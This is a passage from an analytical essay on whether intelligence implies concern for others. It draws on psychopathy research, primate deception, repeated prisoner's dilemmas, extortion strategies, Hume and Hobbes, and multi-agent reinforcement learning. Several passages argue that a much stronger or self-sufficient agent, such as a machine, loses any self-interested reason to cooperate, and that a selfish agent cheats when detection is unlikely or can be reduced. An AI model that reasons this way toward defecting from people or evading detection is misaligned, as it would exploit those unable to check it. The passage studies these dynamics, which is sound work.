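Railton similarly argues that psychopathic people have a general impairment, even though they can still do well on a test, so they aren't really examples of high intelligence without concern for others.

This describes many psychopathic prisoners well, but it doesn't explain why a lack of concern would cause the impairment. In Michels's results, lower intelligence was associated with impulsiveness and crime, but not with the tendency to manipulate. A person can be manipulative without being very impulsive. Madoff, for example, kept a complicated lie consistent for years, which takes attention and self-control.

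However, there is less evidence for brilliant schemers than their reputation suggests. Michels points out that there is no convincing evidence that people who score high on tests of Machiavellianism plan carefully, and that being willing to manipulate others doesn't make someone good at it. Michels also doubts that people with dark traits get ahead at all. If they don't, there is no need to explain how they succeed without being more intelligent than other people.

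The workplace is one place to check. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, combined 245 samples with 43,907 people. They looked at how well people did their jobs and at counterproductive behaviour, such as theft, sabotage and abuse of colleagues. After correction for measurement error, the correlations were:

| Trait | Job performance | Counterproductive behaviour |
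|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −0.07 | 0.25 |
| Narcissism | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| Psychopathy | −0.10 | 0.07 |

O'Boyle and colleagues explain the results with social exchange theory, according to which working relationships depend on people returning favours and trusting each other to do so. Someone who takes without giving back may fool a colleague once, but in time colleagues notice and protect themselves, and the manipulator loses the help that everyone else can count on.

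So manipulators tend to perform slightly worse at work. Together, the three traits explain about 1% of the variation in job performance, compared with 28% for counterproductive behaviour. Many of the samples came from the police, where the rules are strict, and the researchers cite evidence that Machiavellians do better in loosely organised workplaces.

Job performance also measures success by the employer's standards. A clerk who steals from the till and gets away with it is a bad employee, but may be achieving exactly what the clerk wants. These figures don't measure how often manipulators achieve their own goals. The explanation from social exchange depends on colleagues finding out, so it gives a manipulator a reason either to behave better or to become harder to catch.

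### Exploiting a community and building one

Some biologists think primates became intelligent in large part because intelligence helped them outwit others. This is the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten made famous in a 1988 book. A monkey in a large group has to keep track of rivals, allies and relatives, and predict what they will do. Cleverer monkeys do this better, so they get more food and more mates, and their descendants have to be cleverer still to compete with each other.

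Byrne and Whiten collected examples of deception from people who study primates in the wild. In one, a young baboon called Paul watched an adult female dig up a plant bulb, which is hard work for a small baboon. Paul looked around and screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother, who ranked above the other female, ran over and chased her away, and Paul ate the bulb.

In 2004 Byrne and Nadia Corp used such records to compare 18 species. They adjusted for how long researchers had watched each one, since closely studied animals have more chances to be seen deceiving others. Species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that is especially large in monkeys and apes, deceived each other more often. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor the size of the group had a significant effect.

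This contrasts with Burkart's experiment on food sharing, in which the species with bigger brains weren't more generous. But the evidence on deception is anecdotal, and a clever animal may simply do more of everything, including forming alliances and making up after fights. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis covers these skills too. Despite its name, it has little to do with Machiavellianism as a personality trait, and it doesn't predict that people who score high on that trait will be cleverer.

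Railton gives a very different account of human intelligence. A two-year-old child solves problems alone about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age. But the child will also work with someone on a task and then share the rewards, which even adult chimpanzees don't do spontaneously. This cooperation is how people come to have languages and knowledge that build up over generations. A language survives only if enough speakers use it honestly and helpfully, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to listen.

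Railton therefore distinguishes exploiting a community from building one. In his view, successful manipulators take advantage of people who trust each other. In a typical trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. A purely selfish second player keeps everything. People with high Machiavellianism scores are more likely to play such games selfishly, but Railton notes that selfish play is not the norm in any known human society, and that the societies that work together best depart from it the most.

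He gives the example of a fleet of self-driving cars. If the cars share what they learn on the road, each can soon handle situations it has never met. They all learn much more slowly if each keeps its data to gain an advantage over the others.

Every clever manipulator learned to speak, read and count from people who were mostly honest and kind. A population made up entirely of Madoffs would probably never have created a stock market to exploit. The human cases therefore can't refute the idea that intelligence depends on concern for others somewhere in the community. This is a better defence of the link between intelligence and concern than the claim that manipulators are stupid.

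But the defence relies on the concern of the people around the intelligent agent, not of the agent itself. It gives no reason to expect a newcomer to an established community to share its founders' motives. And although building a community takes cooperation, people may cooperate because it benefits them rather than because they care about others.

### Caring about some and not others

Most objections to using human manipulators as evidence treat them as defective people who are impulsive, bad at reading emotions, or unable to build anything that lasts. Ordinary people don't have these defects. They plan ahead, love their families and keep hospitals and universities running. Yet they also show how little an intelligent agent may care about those outside its circle.

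People kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year, most of them chickens, and many of those chickens spend their lives in crowded sheds. Suppose a shopper saves 8 by buying a chicken from such a shed instead of one that lived outdoors, and that the worse life lowers the bird's welfare by 40, measured in the same units. If λ is the weight the shopper gives to a chicken's welfare, the cheaper chicken is worth 8 − 40λ more to the shopper, who will buy it if λ is below 0.2. The same shopper might pay a vet thousands to save a dog. A higher IQ would help the shopper find the best price, but it wouldn't change λ.

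Some shoppers who don't know what happens on farms, or avoid thinking about it, would care if they understood. But most of the ethicists in Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey thought it wrong to eat mammals regularly, and this made little difference to what they ate for dinner.

Humans show this pattern too. The citizens of ancient Athens developed democracy, drama and philosophy, and they kept slaves. They cared a lot about one another and were very good at building a community. Railton's distinction excludes Madoff but not the Athenians, because they were both builders and exploiters.

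Ordinary people care about somebody, so they can't show that intelligence is possible with no concern at all. For that we still need the psychopathic cases, despite their complications. But it makes little difference to a slave or a chicken whether the person in charge cares about nobody or only about someone else. Farmed animals also have almost no way to bargain, retaliate or refuse to deal with people who treat them badly, so a farmer who has no concern for them seldom faces the consequences that a manipulative colleague does.

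## Cooperation from self-interest

An agent with no concern for anyone might still behave well toward people who can refuse to trade, warn their friends or hit back. Most people deal with others who can do these things, whereas a farmer can mistreat chickens at little risk. If self-interest led every intelligent agent to behave well in all circumstances, we wouldn't need such agents to care about us, as long as they understood what was good for them.

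### How punishment makes cooperation pay

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a player with concern weight λ = 0 defects. Now suppose two such players keep playing each other with the same payoffs. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each follows grim trigger, a rule of cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever.

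What a player does now depends on how much it values later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number from 0 to 1, measures this. A payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff in the round after that counts δ² times as much, and so on. One can also read δ as the chance that there will be another round at all. The player has two options to compare:

- If it always cooperates, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).
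- If it defects now, it gets 4 in this round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ must be at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. The numerator is what the player gains by defecting once, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from exploiting the other player and the payoff from a round of permanent conflict. At δ = 0.5, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting is worth 5, but at δ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting is worth 4.25.

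Intelligence helps here, because a player has to foresee the punishment to be deterred by it. The calculation shows that selfish players can cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. If both players always defect, neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, however patient it is.

Concern and patience can substitute for each other. A player with concern weight λ values mutual cooperation at 3 + 3λ, exploiting the other at 4, and mutual defection at 1 + λ, so the threshold for δ becomes (1 − 3λ)/(3 − λ). At λ = 0.2, the threshold is 1/7. Someone who watches two players cooperate for years therefore can't tell whether they care about each other or are just patient.

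The difference appears in the last round, if the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten of a ten-round game, so selfish players defect. Defecting in round nine can't change what happens in round ten, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to round one. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is known, and that cooperation becomes feasible when players can't anticipate the end. A player with λ = 0.5 would cooperate with a cooperator even in a known last round, because cooperating is worth 4.5 to it and defecting is worth 4.

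A chance to cheat secretly has a similar effect. Suppose the other player notices cheating with probability q and keeps cooperating if it doesn't notice. Cheating once gains 1. If the other player notices, the cheater loses 2 in every later round, for a total discounted loss of 2δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 that loss is 18, so a selfish player cheats whenever q is below 1/18, or about 6%. A more patient player cheats only at a lower q, but any selfish player cheats when q is zero, however patient it is. A more intelligent player may also find ways to reduce q.

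### When one side is much stronger

So far the players have been equally able to hurt each other. Suppose instead that one is much stronger, and that permanent conflict, which is what mutual defection amounts to, costs it less. If nothing else changes, the stronger agent needs more patience before cooperation is worthwhile:

| Stronger agent's payoff from conflict | Smallest δ at which it cooperates |
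|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 2.5 | 2/3 |
| 2.9 | 10/11 |
| 3 | 1 |

When the stronger agent's payoff from conflict is 3, the same as from cooperation, the threat of conflict no longer deters it from defecting. It will then defect if it is even slightly impatient, however patient and trustworthy the weaker agent is.

The weaker agent could try to avoid conflict by giving the stronger agent part of its payoff. If it gives 0.5 in each round where both cooperate, the stronger agent gets 3.5, and the threshold falls from 1 to 1/2. The weaker agent keeps 2.5, which is better than the 1 it would get from conflict. But it has to give more as the stronger agent's prospects in a conflict improve, and an agent that can take everything has no reason to accept a share.

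An agent with real concern for the other would keep cooperating after it became the stronger of the two. With λ = 0.5, it values mutual cooperation at 4.5, exploiting the weaker agent at 4 and conflict at 3.5. A patient agent with λ = 0 would have behaved the same way while the two were equals.

Hume discusses the same situation in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks we ought to be gentle with them out of humanity, but that rules of justice and property would have no place in "so unequal a confederacy", because those rules exist to benefit parties who need something from each other. As *Hume on Resentment* explains, the creatures can obey, give up their possessions and resent their position, but neither take part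 in the conventions that create rights nor benefit from them.

Hume says this is plainly our situation with animals. He adds that Europeans' great superiority over the peoples they colonised tempted them to think their situation with those peoples was the same, and that they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". If he is right, unequal power can weaken concern for others as well as remove the need to cooperate with them. Hume also concludes that a being that could supply all its own needs and never had to deal with anyone would be incapable of justice. A machine that could run its own factories and power stations would come close to that description.

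Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), gives the best-known argument that self-interest is enough for cooperation. He starts from the claim that people are roughly equal, since "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", whether by a secret plot or by joining with others. So everyone has reason to seek peace and keep agreements. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he answers an opponent he calls the Foole, who says it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so is to one's advantage. The Foole's best case is a gain so large that the winner can ignore both other people's disapproval and their power.

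Hobbes replies that a gamble may turn out well and still have been unreasonable. Nobody can stay safe by their own strength or wit, so everybody needs allies. Someone who breaks agreements shows that they think it reasonable to deceive the people who help them, so a society will admit or keep them only by mistake. Nobody can sensibly rely on that mistake. Seizing a throne is unreasonable for similar reasons, since the attempt will probably fail, and success teaches others to try the same.

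Hobbes's reply is good advice for anyone who is about as strong and clever as their neighbours, but an agent that doesn't need allies has no reason to fear losing them. His point that nobody can count on other people's mistakes also depends on the limits of human foresight, since an agent that could predict those mistakes accurately could rely on them. And someone who cheats without being noticed hasn't shown others that they can't be trusted. The reply gets weaker as the gap in ability grows, although the Foole would still have to be sure that the gap was large enough.

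### Whether more intelligent people cooperate more

Hobbes's argument implies that, among equals, people who are better at foreseeing consequences will cooperate more. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) tested this with students at the University of Warwick. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 people took part.

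The students first took a test of abstract reasoning. Two days later they came back to play in sessions grouped by score, so that high scorers played together and low scorers played together. The researchers didn't tell the students how they had formed the groups, and when they later asked roughly 100 of them to guess, only one or two mentioned intelligence. For comparison, other sessions mixed students of all scores.

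In the main game, players got 48 each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. When a game ended, each player started again with a new, anonymous partner, and this usually went on for 45 minutes.

The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in the first few games, but cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones. In the mixed sessions, both high and low scorers came to cooperate more and their earnings converged, so the high scorers don't seem to have been exploiting the others. Over the first 12 games, people in low-scoring sessions cooperated about 14 percentage points less than people in mixed sessions, and earned about 3.5 fewer points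 a round as a result.

Proto and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the more intelligent students cooperated more because they were nicer. At the end of the sessions, they asked students whether they cooperated because it felt like the right thing or because it made them feel nice, and the two groups gave similar answers. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one high-scoring session, where it rose.

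Selfish players could still have cooperated with a 50% chance of another round. With these payoffs, grim trigger (cooperating until the partner defects, then always defecting) can sustain cooperation if that chance is at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, and both versions were far above this. But cooperating first is risky, because the partner may defect. Suppose players choose between grim trigger and always defecting. With a 75% chance of another round, grim trigger earns more on average if at least 16% of partners also choose it. With a 50% chance, at least 38% must choose it. The high scorers apparently responded to this difference.

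Much of the gap came from small lapses. After a round in which both players had cooperated, low scorers were more likely to defect, which gained them 2 points immediately but usually lost them much more later. Psychologists call this kind of failure, knowing a rule but not applying it, goal neglect. Such defections made up only about 2.5% of choices overall, but each one could provoke retaliation and make both players less trusting in later games. By the last five games, low scorers were playing a strategy of constant defection an estimated 44% of the time, although conditional cooperation would have earned them 28% more. Among high scorers, that share had fallen below 5%. High scorers were also, if anything, quicker to punish a partner who defected.

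The researchers checked this explanation with games in which nobody could gain in the short term by breaking an agreement. In the stag hunt, for example, players do best by choosing the same risky option, and neither benefits from deserting the other. Both groups quickly learned to cooperate in this game and kept cooperating. Intelligence made a difference only when people had to give up an immediate gain for a larger one later.

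The study also grouped people by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust and so is closer to a measure of concern for others. People in the more agreeable groups were about 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of a game, but the difference was small in the long run. In these games, concern may have affected whether people cooperated at the start, while intelligence affected what they learned as they played.

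One older result is harder to explain by self-interest alone. Proto and colleagues cite an experiment by Burks and colleagues (2009) in which people played a trust game only once. More intelligent people sent more money to their partners. When deciding how much to send back, they also returned more to partners who had been generous and less to those who hadn't. A selfish player would return nothing, because there was no next round. More intelligent people may care more about fairness, or they may have been following a habit that serves them well in ordinary life.

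In two early sessions, Proto and colleagues told people their own test score and the session's average, but not their partner's score. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) had 100 people in Germany play the same prisoner's dilemma, again with a 75% chance of another round. In half the sessions, each player saw a line marked with their own score on the reasoning test and their partner's approximate score.

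Over the whole session, the information cut the odds that a player would cooperate in the first round of a game by about 70%. The gap at the tenth game was about 15 percentage points, which is smaller than the odds figure suggests but still substantial. Cooperation fell most when the partners' scores were far apart. The change came mainly from players who could see that they had the higher score, while the behaviour of lower scorers didn't change significantly. As a result, the odds that a lower scorer would cooperate in the first round while their partner defected went up by about 80%.

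It isn't clear why the higher scorers defected. They may have expected less able partners to defect and wanted to protect themselves, or expected them to cooperate naively and wanted to take advantage. Lambrecht and colleagues favoured the second explanation in the introduction to a 2021 version of the paper, but the published abstract says that higher scorers trusted their partners less. Neither expectation was right, and defecting didn't significantly raise the higher scorers' earnings. Later in the session, they went back to cooperating about as much as players who had no information.

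So intelligent people learned that cooperating benefited them, but only because defecting kept failing. Their scores gave them no extra power over their partners, who could punish them as easily as before. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they would have stopped defecting if they could have gotten away with it.

Lambrecht and colleagues found a more generous response in another game, in which two players earn nothing unless they agree on one of two outcomes, and each prefers a different one. When a player's preferred outcome paid them 48 and the other paid 25, players who knew they had the higher score pushed for their own preference. When the payoffs were 48 and 12, they gave way more often. The researchers suggest that the larger inequality made it obvious who should give way, perhaps as compensation. Giving way could be a sign of concern for the other player, but it is also sensible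 when the alternative is to earn nothing.

### Extortion

Even when a selfish agent cooperates, it may not cooperate fairly. Grim trigger gives both players 3 a round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force an opponent to accept less. Theorists had long assumed that no simple strategy could do this.

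With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an extortioner could decide whether to cooperate as follows:

- After both cooperated, it cooperates with probability 0.8.
- After it cooperated and the other defected, it cooperates with probability 0.5.
- After it defected and the other cooperated, it cooperates with probability 0.3.
- After both defected, it always defects.

These numbers come from Press and Dyson's formula with an extortion factor of 3. This means that, whatever the other player does, the extortioner's average gain above the conflict payoff of 1 will be three times the other player's gain. Some long-run averages are:

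| How often the other player cooperates | Extortioner's average | Other player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Never | 1 | 1 |

Against a player who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 60% of rounds. It cooperates enough to make giving in worthwhile, but never enough to make the deal equal. A player who tries to raise their own score will learn to cooperate fully, which gives the extortioner a score of 3.4, more than it could get from a fair arrangement.

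Press and Dyson point out that a victim with a theory of mind may realise that the extortioner might change its strategy. The victim can then refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' scores, in the hope of a better offer. This fails if the extortioner's strategy is fixed. Here, understanding the other player helps the victim resist, but it also helps the extortioner judge whether the victim will give in.

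Extortioners do badly against each other. When two meet, they sooner or later both defect and never cooperate again, so each then gets 1 per round. As an extortionate strategy spreads through a population, it therefore meets more copies of itself and does worse. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) concludes that extortioners could escape this problem by recognising one another, but only briefly, because their opponents would evolve to counter the advantage.

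Stubborn opponents can also make extortion unprofitable. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. Some of them are generous. One always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and cooperates with probability 0.5 after being exploited, 0.7 after exploiting the other player, and 0.2 after mutual defection. Against this strategy, an extortioner with a factor of 3 averages 2.2, but its average rises towards 3 as it lowers the factor towards 1, an equal split. An extortioner that adjusts its demands to earn more will therefore end up fair.

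Refusing to give in works only if the victim can tolerate lower payoffs while waiting for the extortioner to relent. While the extortioner keeps its factor at 3, the unbending player averages only 1.4, compared with 1.8 for giving in. Refusing also works only against an extortioner that learns from its losses.

Chen and Fu describe experiments in which people often refused to cooperate fully with extortionate computer programs because they wanted fairness. The programs still scored more than the people, but much less than they could have. In other experiments, extortionate players could earn a bonus for being competitive, and their opponents sometimes stopped trying to discipline them.

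*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports an experiment in which extortion was more successful than generosity. When the game went on long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer, they learned to cooperate with an extortionate program about as much as with a generous one. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may have seen no point in punishing an opponent they didn't expect to learn from it.

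## Learning agents in shared environments

People chose the strategies of those extortionate programs in advance, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to find its own by trial and error. Researchers can put several such agents in one environment, reward each only for its own results, and see whether they learn to cooperate. The agents start with no concern for anyone and were not raised by people who cared about them, so in this respect they make a cleaner test than human subjects.

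In Q-learning, a common method, each agent has a neural network that estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. Call the estimate Q(s, a), where s is what the agent sees and a is the action. After acting, the agent gets a reward r, sees a new situation s′, and moves its estimate towards

r + δ × (the highest Q available in s′),

where δ is the discount factor. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. Only its own reward enters the formula, so its concern weight λ is zero. Another agent affects it much as the weather would, by changing what it sees and earns. Nothing in the rule allows for the fact that the other agent is learning too, so the environment keeps changing in ways the agent doesn't anticipate. Researchers call agents like this independent or naive learners.

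### Gathering and Wolfpack

The founding experiment is in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does so. Cooperating is a single move in the prisoner's dilemma, but in most real dilemmas it takes a long series of actions, which may be harder or easier to learn than defecting. Leibo and colleagues built two games in which cooperating takes such a series of actions.

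In Gathering, two players move around a grid collecting apples. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed time. Players can fire a beam straight ahead, and anyone hit twice is out of the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition. The researchers measured defection by how often agents fired while both were in play.

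The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out, and trained agents for 40 million steps. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and fired less where apples were plentiful or removal was brief. When an agent's firing rate changed during training, it almost always rose. The agents had the same learning rule and the same indifference to each other in every version, so the lower aggression where apples were plentiful came from the environment's payoffs. When apples grow back faster than one player can collect them, a player gains nothing by removing the other.

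In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Defecting means hunting alone, so the researchers counted how many wolves were present at each capture. Agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the second wolf could be farther away. Some pairs met up and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Here too, the agents cooperated because a joint capture gave each of them a larger reward.

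### Larger networks and more patient agents

Leibo and colleagues also compared two sizes of neural network, which they interpret as differences in cognitive capacity. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, probably because the extra capacity helped them learn whichever behaviour was harder. In Gathering, collecting apples peacefully takes almost no attention to the other player, but hitting a moving rival with a beam takes careful aim. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone.

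This is fairly direct evidence that ability alone doesn't make agents behave well. It fits the planner example, where better search did more harm or more good depending on the planner's λ. Here λ stayed at zero, and the difference came from the game. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 32 units by default, so the result is weak evidence about what very intelligent agents would do.

More patient agents, those with a higher δ, defected more in both games. This seems to contradict the theory of repeated games, in which patience supports cooperation. Leibo and colleagues note that people who consider future consequences are also thought to cooperate more.

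Defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma brings a gain now and a loss later, while attacking in Gathering does the reverse. Suppose lining up a shot means missing one apple, but removing the rival brings an extra half an apple in each of the next four rounds. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, those extra apples are worth about 1.55 apples now, so the agent should shoot. At δ = 0.5 they are worth about 0.47, so it should keep eating. A patient agent gives more weight to later gains, whether they come from attack or cooperation. Leibo and colleagues give this kind of explanation only for Gathering. Wolfpack is more puzzling, because waiting for a partner looks like the patient choice.

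Naive learners may fail to cooperate even when they are patient enough to sustain cooperation. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of naive learners on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.96. With the payoffs they used, grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any δ of 0.5 or more. But the agents averaged −1.98 a round, close to the −2 from constant mutual defection and far below the −1 from mutual cooperation. A naive learner can't foresee retaliation, so it can learn about it only from a partner that already retaliates. Early in training, its partner's moves are close to random, so defecting earns more than cooperating. Both agents are therefore defecting by the time either could learn to reciprocate.

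### Rewarding agents for what happens to others

One way to get such agents to cooperate is to change what they want. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried this in two games for five players that have since become standard tests:

- In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply. Clearing it earns nothing, and whoever does it is away from the apples.
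- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and never grow back in a patch that players have stripped bare.

Purely selfish learners did badly at both. They can end up preserving the apples in versions of Harvest where agents can temporarily disable rivals with a beam, but *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes this to agents removing their competitors, not to restraint.

Hughes and colleagues gave each agent a dislike of inequality. Its reward at each step became

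uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is the agent's ordinary reward, N is the number of players, and the sums run over all the other players j. Each e is a running total of a player's rewards in which older ones count for less. The α term penalises the agent for being behind others, which the researchers compare to envy. The β term penalises it for being ahead, which they compare to guilt.

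In a one-round game for two, guilt works like a positive concern weight λ. An agent that is ahead weights its own payoff by 1 − β and the other's by β, so λ = β/(1 − β). In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with β = 0.3 values exploiting a cooperator at 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 2.8. Mutual cooperation gives it 3, so it cooperates too. Envy works like a negative weight, with λ = −α/(1 + α) for an agent that is behind. For α = 5, one of the values that worked best, λ is −5/6.

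Guilt solved the cooperation problem in Clean Up. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleared large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more apples. But most of the group had to be guilty, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. Envy didn't help in Clean Up, but it worked better than guilt in Harvest, where players could give up 1 point to fine another player 50. A single envious agent among five could fine the greedy ones often enough to preserve the apples, though the group lost a huge number of points to fines.

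In both games the designers supplied the motive that led to cooperation, and in Harvest the more effective motive was resentment of others' success. In two smaller experiments, guilty agents pressed a button that gave their own apples to another player, though they could only lose by doing so, and envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, though they gained nothing. A group can therefore share a resource sustainably because one member has something close to spite.

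### How much concern is enough

Social value orientation, a measure that psychologists use to describe how people divide rewards between themselves and others, gives designers a more adjustable motive. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, built it into learning agents and found that training in groups with varied orientations produced particularly capable and adaptable agents. In the version used by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, the reward is

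Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |θ* − θ|,

where θ is the angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The designer chooses the target angle θ* and the strength w. A target of 0° is individualistic, 45° aims at equal rewards, and 90° is altruistic.

SocialJax is a set of nine social dilemmas in which agents train at least 50 times faster than in the earlier standard software, so researchers can compare many versions of a motive. Each motive is represented by an angle, with selfishness at 0°, equality at 45° and altruism at 90°. In Clean Up, the return was 0.02 at 0°, 51 at 45° and 1,411 at 90°. In the open version of Harvest, it was 80 at 0°, 68 at 45° and 255 at 90°. Aiming at equality was therefore not enough to produce high returns, perhaps because agents can also be equal when everyone has very little. In Harvest, some altruistic agents left so many apples for others that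 the group collected fewer than it could have.

Guo and colleagues also let agents exchange rewards. Each keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the other n − 1 players, so it receives

Uᵢ = s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ rⱼ.

An agent's concern weight for each of the others is then λ = (1 − s)/((n − 1) × s). This lets us read off how much concern each game needs. The average returns in five of the games were:

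| Game | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest (open) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Selfish agents did worst in every game, by a margin that depended on the payoffs. They earned 60% of the best result in Coop Mining, where players can mine iron alone or earn more each by mining gold together, but nothing in Clean Up. A λ of 0.25 greatly improved results in Clean Up but barely changed them in Harvest, where one greedy player can eat the last apple in a patch.

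More concern for others wasn't always better. In Clean Up, agents with λ = 1 earned little more than half as much reward as agents with λ = 0.5. When everyone receives the same reward, an agent can't easily tell which of its own actions helped produce it, and an agent that does nothing still gets the reward. This is a problem of learning, which agents that already knew the effects of their actions wouldn't have.

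Designers are still refining these motives. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), for example, combines a preference for others' future rewards with a preference for a more equal distribution of those rewards.

All these methods tell each agent what the others earned, which people never know directly about each other. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed this information in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same predictor to what it observes happening to another agent. In effect, it estimates what it would have earned in the other's place. This estimate then goes into a term for guilt and envy, social value orientation or simple benevolence.

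In Clean Up, and in a game where some players must give up reward to pull a lever so that others can leave a room, these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In Harvest they produced less, though still more than selfish learners. The most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing, because some agent had to clean or pull the lever. The method also works best when all the agents have the same goals. If they don't, an agent helps others as if they shared its own goals.

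This resembles the mechanism in Sutskever's argument, since each agent understands others by reusing a model of itself. But the model only estimates how another agent is doing. Mohamed and colleagues had to add a separate term to make the agent care about the other's welfare, and they compare the two parts to cognitive empathy and the motivation to help. Their experiment doesn't rule out that concern could emerge in some other design from using the same mechanism to model oneself and others.

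Greater general ability hasn't removed the need for such motives either. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of language-model agents on a harder version of Harvest, and every team eventually used up the apples.

### Learning how others learn

Agents can also learn to cooperate while caring only about their own reward, if they take account of how their behaviour affects what others learn. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the adjustable settings of two agents' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ for the total discounted reward each can expect. A naive learner repeatedly makes the change

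θ₁ ← θ₁ + a × ∇₁V₁,

where a is the size of the step and ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which changing its own settings raises its reward fastest. This treats θ₂ as fixed. The method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, known as LOLA, assumes that the other agent is about to take a naive step of size b, and adds a term for it:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + a × ∇₁V₁ + a × b × (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in the other agent's settings would affect agent 1's reward, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's settings alter the direction in which the other agent will learn. Agent 1 can multiply them to work out how to behave so that the other agent learns something useful to agent 1. The formula uses the other agent's reward, V₂, only to predict what that agent will do, so λ is still zero.

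Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 points a round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, close to the −1 of full cooperation. They played tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for naive learners. In the Coin Game, a player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is the other player's colour. Naive learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour, or about 60% when they had to infer the other agent's strategy from its behaviour.

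The designers produced this cooperation by giving the agents a better model of each other, without adding a new motive. The same ability let the agents take advantage of others that lacked it. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners would have, but the LOLA agent gained more.

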